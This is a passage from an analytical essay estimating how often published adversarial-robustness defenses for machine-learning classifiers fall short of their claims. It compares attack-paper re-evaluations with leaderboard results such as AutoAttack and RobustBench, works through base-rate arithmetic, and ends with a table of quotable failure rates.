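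The two kinds of test also measure different things. An attack paper compares a defense with its claim, while a leaderboard reports what accuracy is left. An attack paper would call adversarial interpolation training broken, because it kept little more than half of its claimed accuracy, but on the leaderboard it is just a model in the lower part of the table. Croce and Hein's study from 2020 makes it possible to hold the defenses fixed and change only the threshold:

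| What counts as failure in the AutoAttack study | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any fall below the published accuracy | 57 of 58 results | 98% |
| A fall of more than 10 points | 20 of 58 results | 34% |
| A fall of more than 30 points | 10 of 58 results | 17% |
| Less than 2% accuracy left | 6 of 55 models | 11% |

The top row looks like a batch test and the bottom row looks like a leaderboard, though they come from the same experiments.

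Leaderboards also count near-copies separately. Carlini and colleagues expect an attack on one variant of adversarial training to work on the others, so RobustBench's 98 models represent far fewer than 98 independent successes. A single, much better attack on adversarial training could break most of them.

Suppose a field has ten flawed ideas with one paper each, and one sound idea with 40 papers. Testing one defense per idea would give a failure rate of 10 in 11, or 91%. A leaderboard that included every paper would show 10 failures in 50, or 20%. If the flawed designs were ineligible for the leaderboard, it would show no failures.

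### What to expect from a new defense

These rates are most useful to someone reading a paper about a new defense that outsiders haven't tested. The reader needs a base rate, the share of similar defenses that fail when properly tested, and has to decide which defenses are similar.

#### The case for expecting failure

The two whole-conference tests included nine defenses that had no proof, weren't adversarial training and claimed to resist white-box attackers. All nine failed against a white-box attacker, and nobody had picked them for looking weak. If they are treated as a random sample, the lower limit on the failure rate is 66%, or 59% without the two whose designers' claims are open to dispute (the LID detector and HGD). However, setting adversarial training aside after seeing that it held makes the rest look more uniform than they might have seemed in advance, and all nine date from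 2018.

The other four studies add 39 defenses of many kinds, and all 39 did worse than claimed. If 20% of such defenses were sound, a random sample of 39 would all fail only about once in 6,000 tries (0.8³⁹). So either the true failure rate is above 80%, or the attackers were very good at avoiding sound defenses. The second explanation is possible, but several teams would have had to avoid them while choosing defenses in different ways.

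There is also reason to expect new defenses to repeat the pattern. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break their thirteen defenses, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that variants of known, simple attacks still regularly break defenses from top conferences.

The designers' own tests should barely change the reader's mind, because nearly every published defense passes them. Suppose 80% of new defenses are flawed, sound ones always pass their designers' tests, and flawed ones pass 90% of the time. Among those that pass, the flawed share is

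(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) = 78%.

An outside attack that would catch four in five flawed defenses is worth much more. If the defense survives it, the chance of a flaw falls from 80% to 44%:

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2) = 44%.

The numbers are invented, but real ones would have to be very different to make a designer's own evaluation reassuring.

A published defense's claims are probably exaggerated, but the defense is not always useless. Of the 48 defenses in the batch tests other than the two ICLR forms of adversarial training, 42 (88%) had exaggerated claims, even if six borderline cases are not counted as exaggerated. Fewer failed badly. Under each study's stricter threshold, the count is 5 of 10 detectors, 10 of 13 conference defenses, 4 of 9 test-time defenses and all 9 from the two whole-conference tests, or 28 of 41 (68%). This total excludes the graph study, which has no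 comparable threshold.

A prior of around 80% that a new defense of this kind falls well short of its claim seems fair, with some allowance for how attackers chose their targets. This is a judgement informed by the counts, and someone who thinks attackers were very selective could reasonably choose a lower figure.

#### The case against applying it to everything

An 80% prior of failure would be badly wrong for a certified defense, which is better assessed by checking the proof and the code for mistakes.

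It would also be wrong for ordinary adversarial training, whose claimed accuracy AutoAttack lowered by only 3 points. A paper that adds something to adversarial training is harder to judge because it makes two claims with very different base rates. The underlying network will probably keep most of its robustness, but the claimed improvement could easily vanish, as it did for MeanSparse and most of the test-time defenses.

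The failure rate for all defenses depends heavily on what share of them fall into these safer groups, and nobody has counted them. Suppose 10% of adversarial training and certified papers fail, and 90% of the rest do. If the safer groups make up 20% of the literature, the overall rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 74%. If they make up half, it is 50%, and if they make up 80%, it is 26%. So knowing the rate within each group would not be enough to tell whether most published defenses fail.

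The prior applies to claims about white-box attackers. A weaker claim, such as protection from an attacker who can only send queries, is harder to refute. Refuting a claim also doesn't show that the technique behind it is useless. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the ideas they attacked may well improve robustness, although anyone claiming so would need a strong adaptive evaluation to support the claim.

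### Rates that can be quoted

| Group | What counts as failure | Rate | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-certified white-box defenses at ICLR 2018 | Falls well short of the claim | 7 of 9 (78%) | Exact for this group |
| All defense papers at ICLR 2018 | Same | 54% to 85% of 13 papers | Allows for the untested papers |
| Defenses chosen by attackers in four studies | Any shortfall from the claim, or evasion of a detector | 39 of 39 (100%) | Only these defenses |
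| Defenses in the 2020 AutoAttack study | At least one model's published accuracy was over 10 points too high | 12 of 35 (34%) | Defenses with available models or code, many using adversarial training; better attacks could raise it |
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10, April 2026 | Best known accuracy under 2% | 4 of 98 models (4%) | Models that meet the entry conditions; says nothing about false claims |
| The 1,652 possible defenses | Falls short of the claim | 3.0% to 99.9% | Too wide to use as an estimate |
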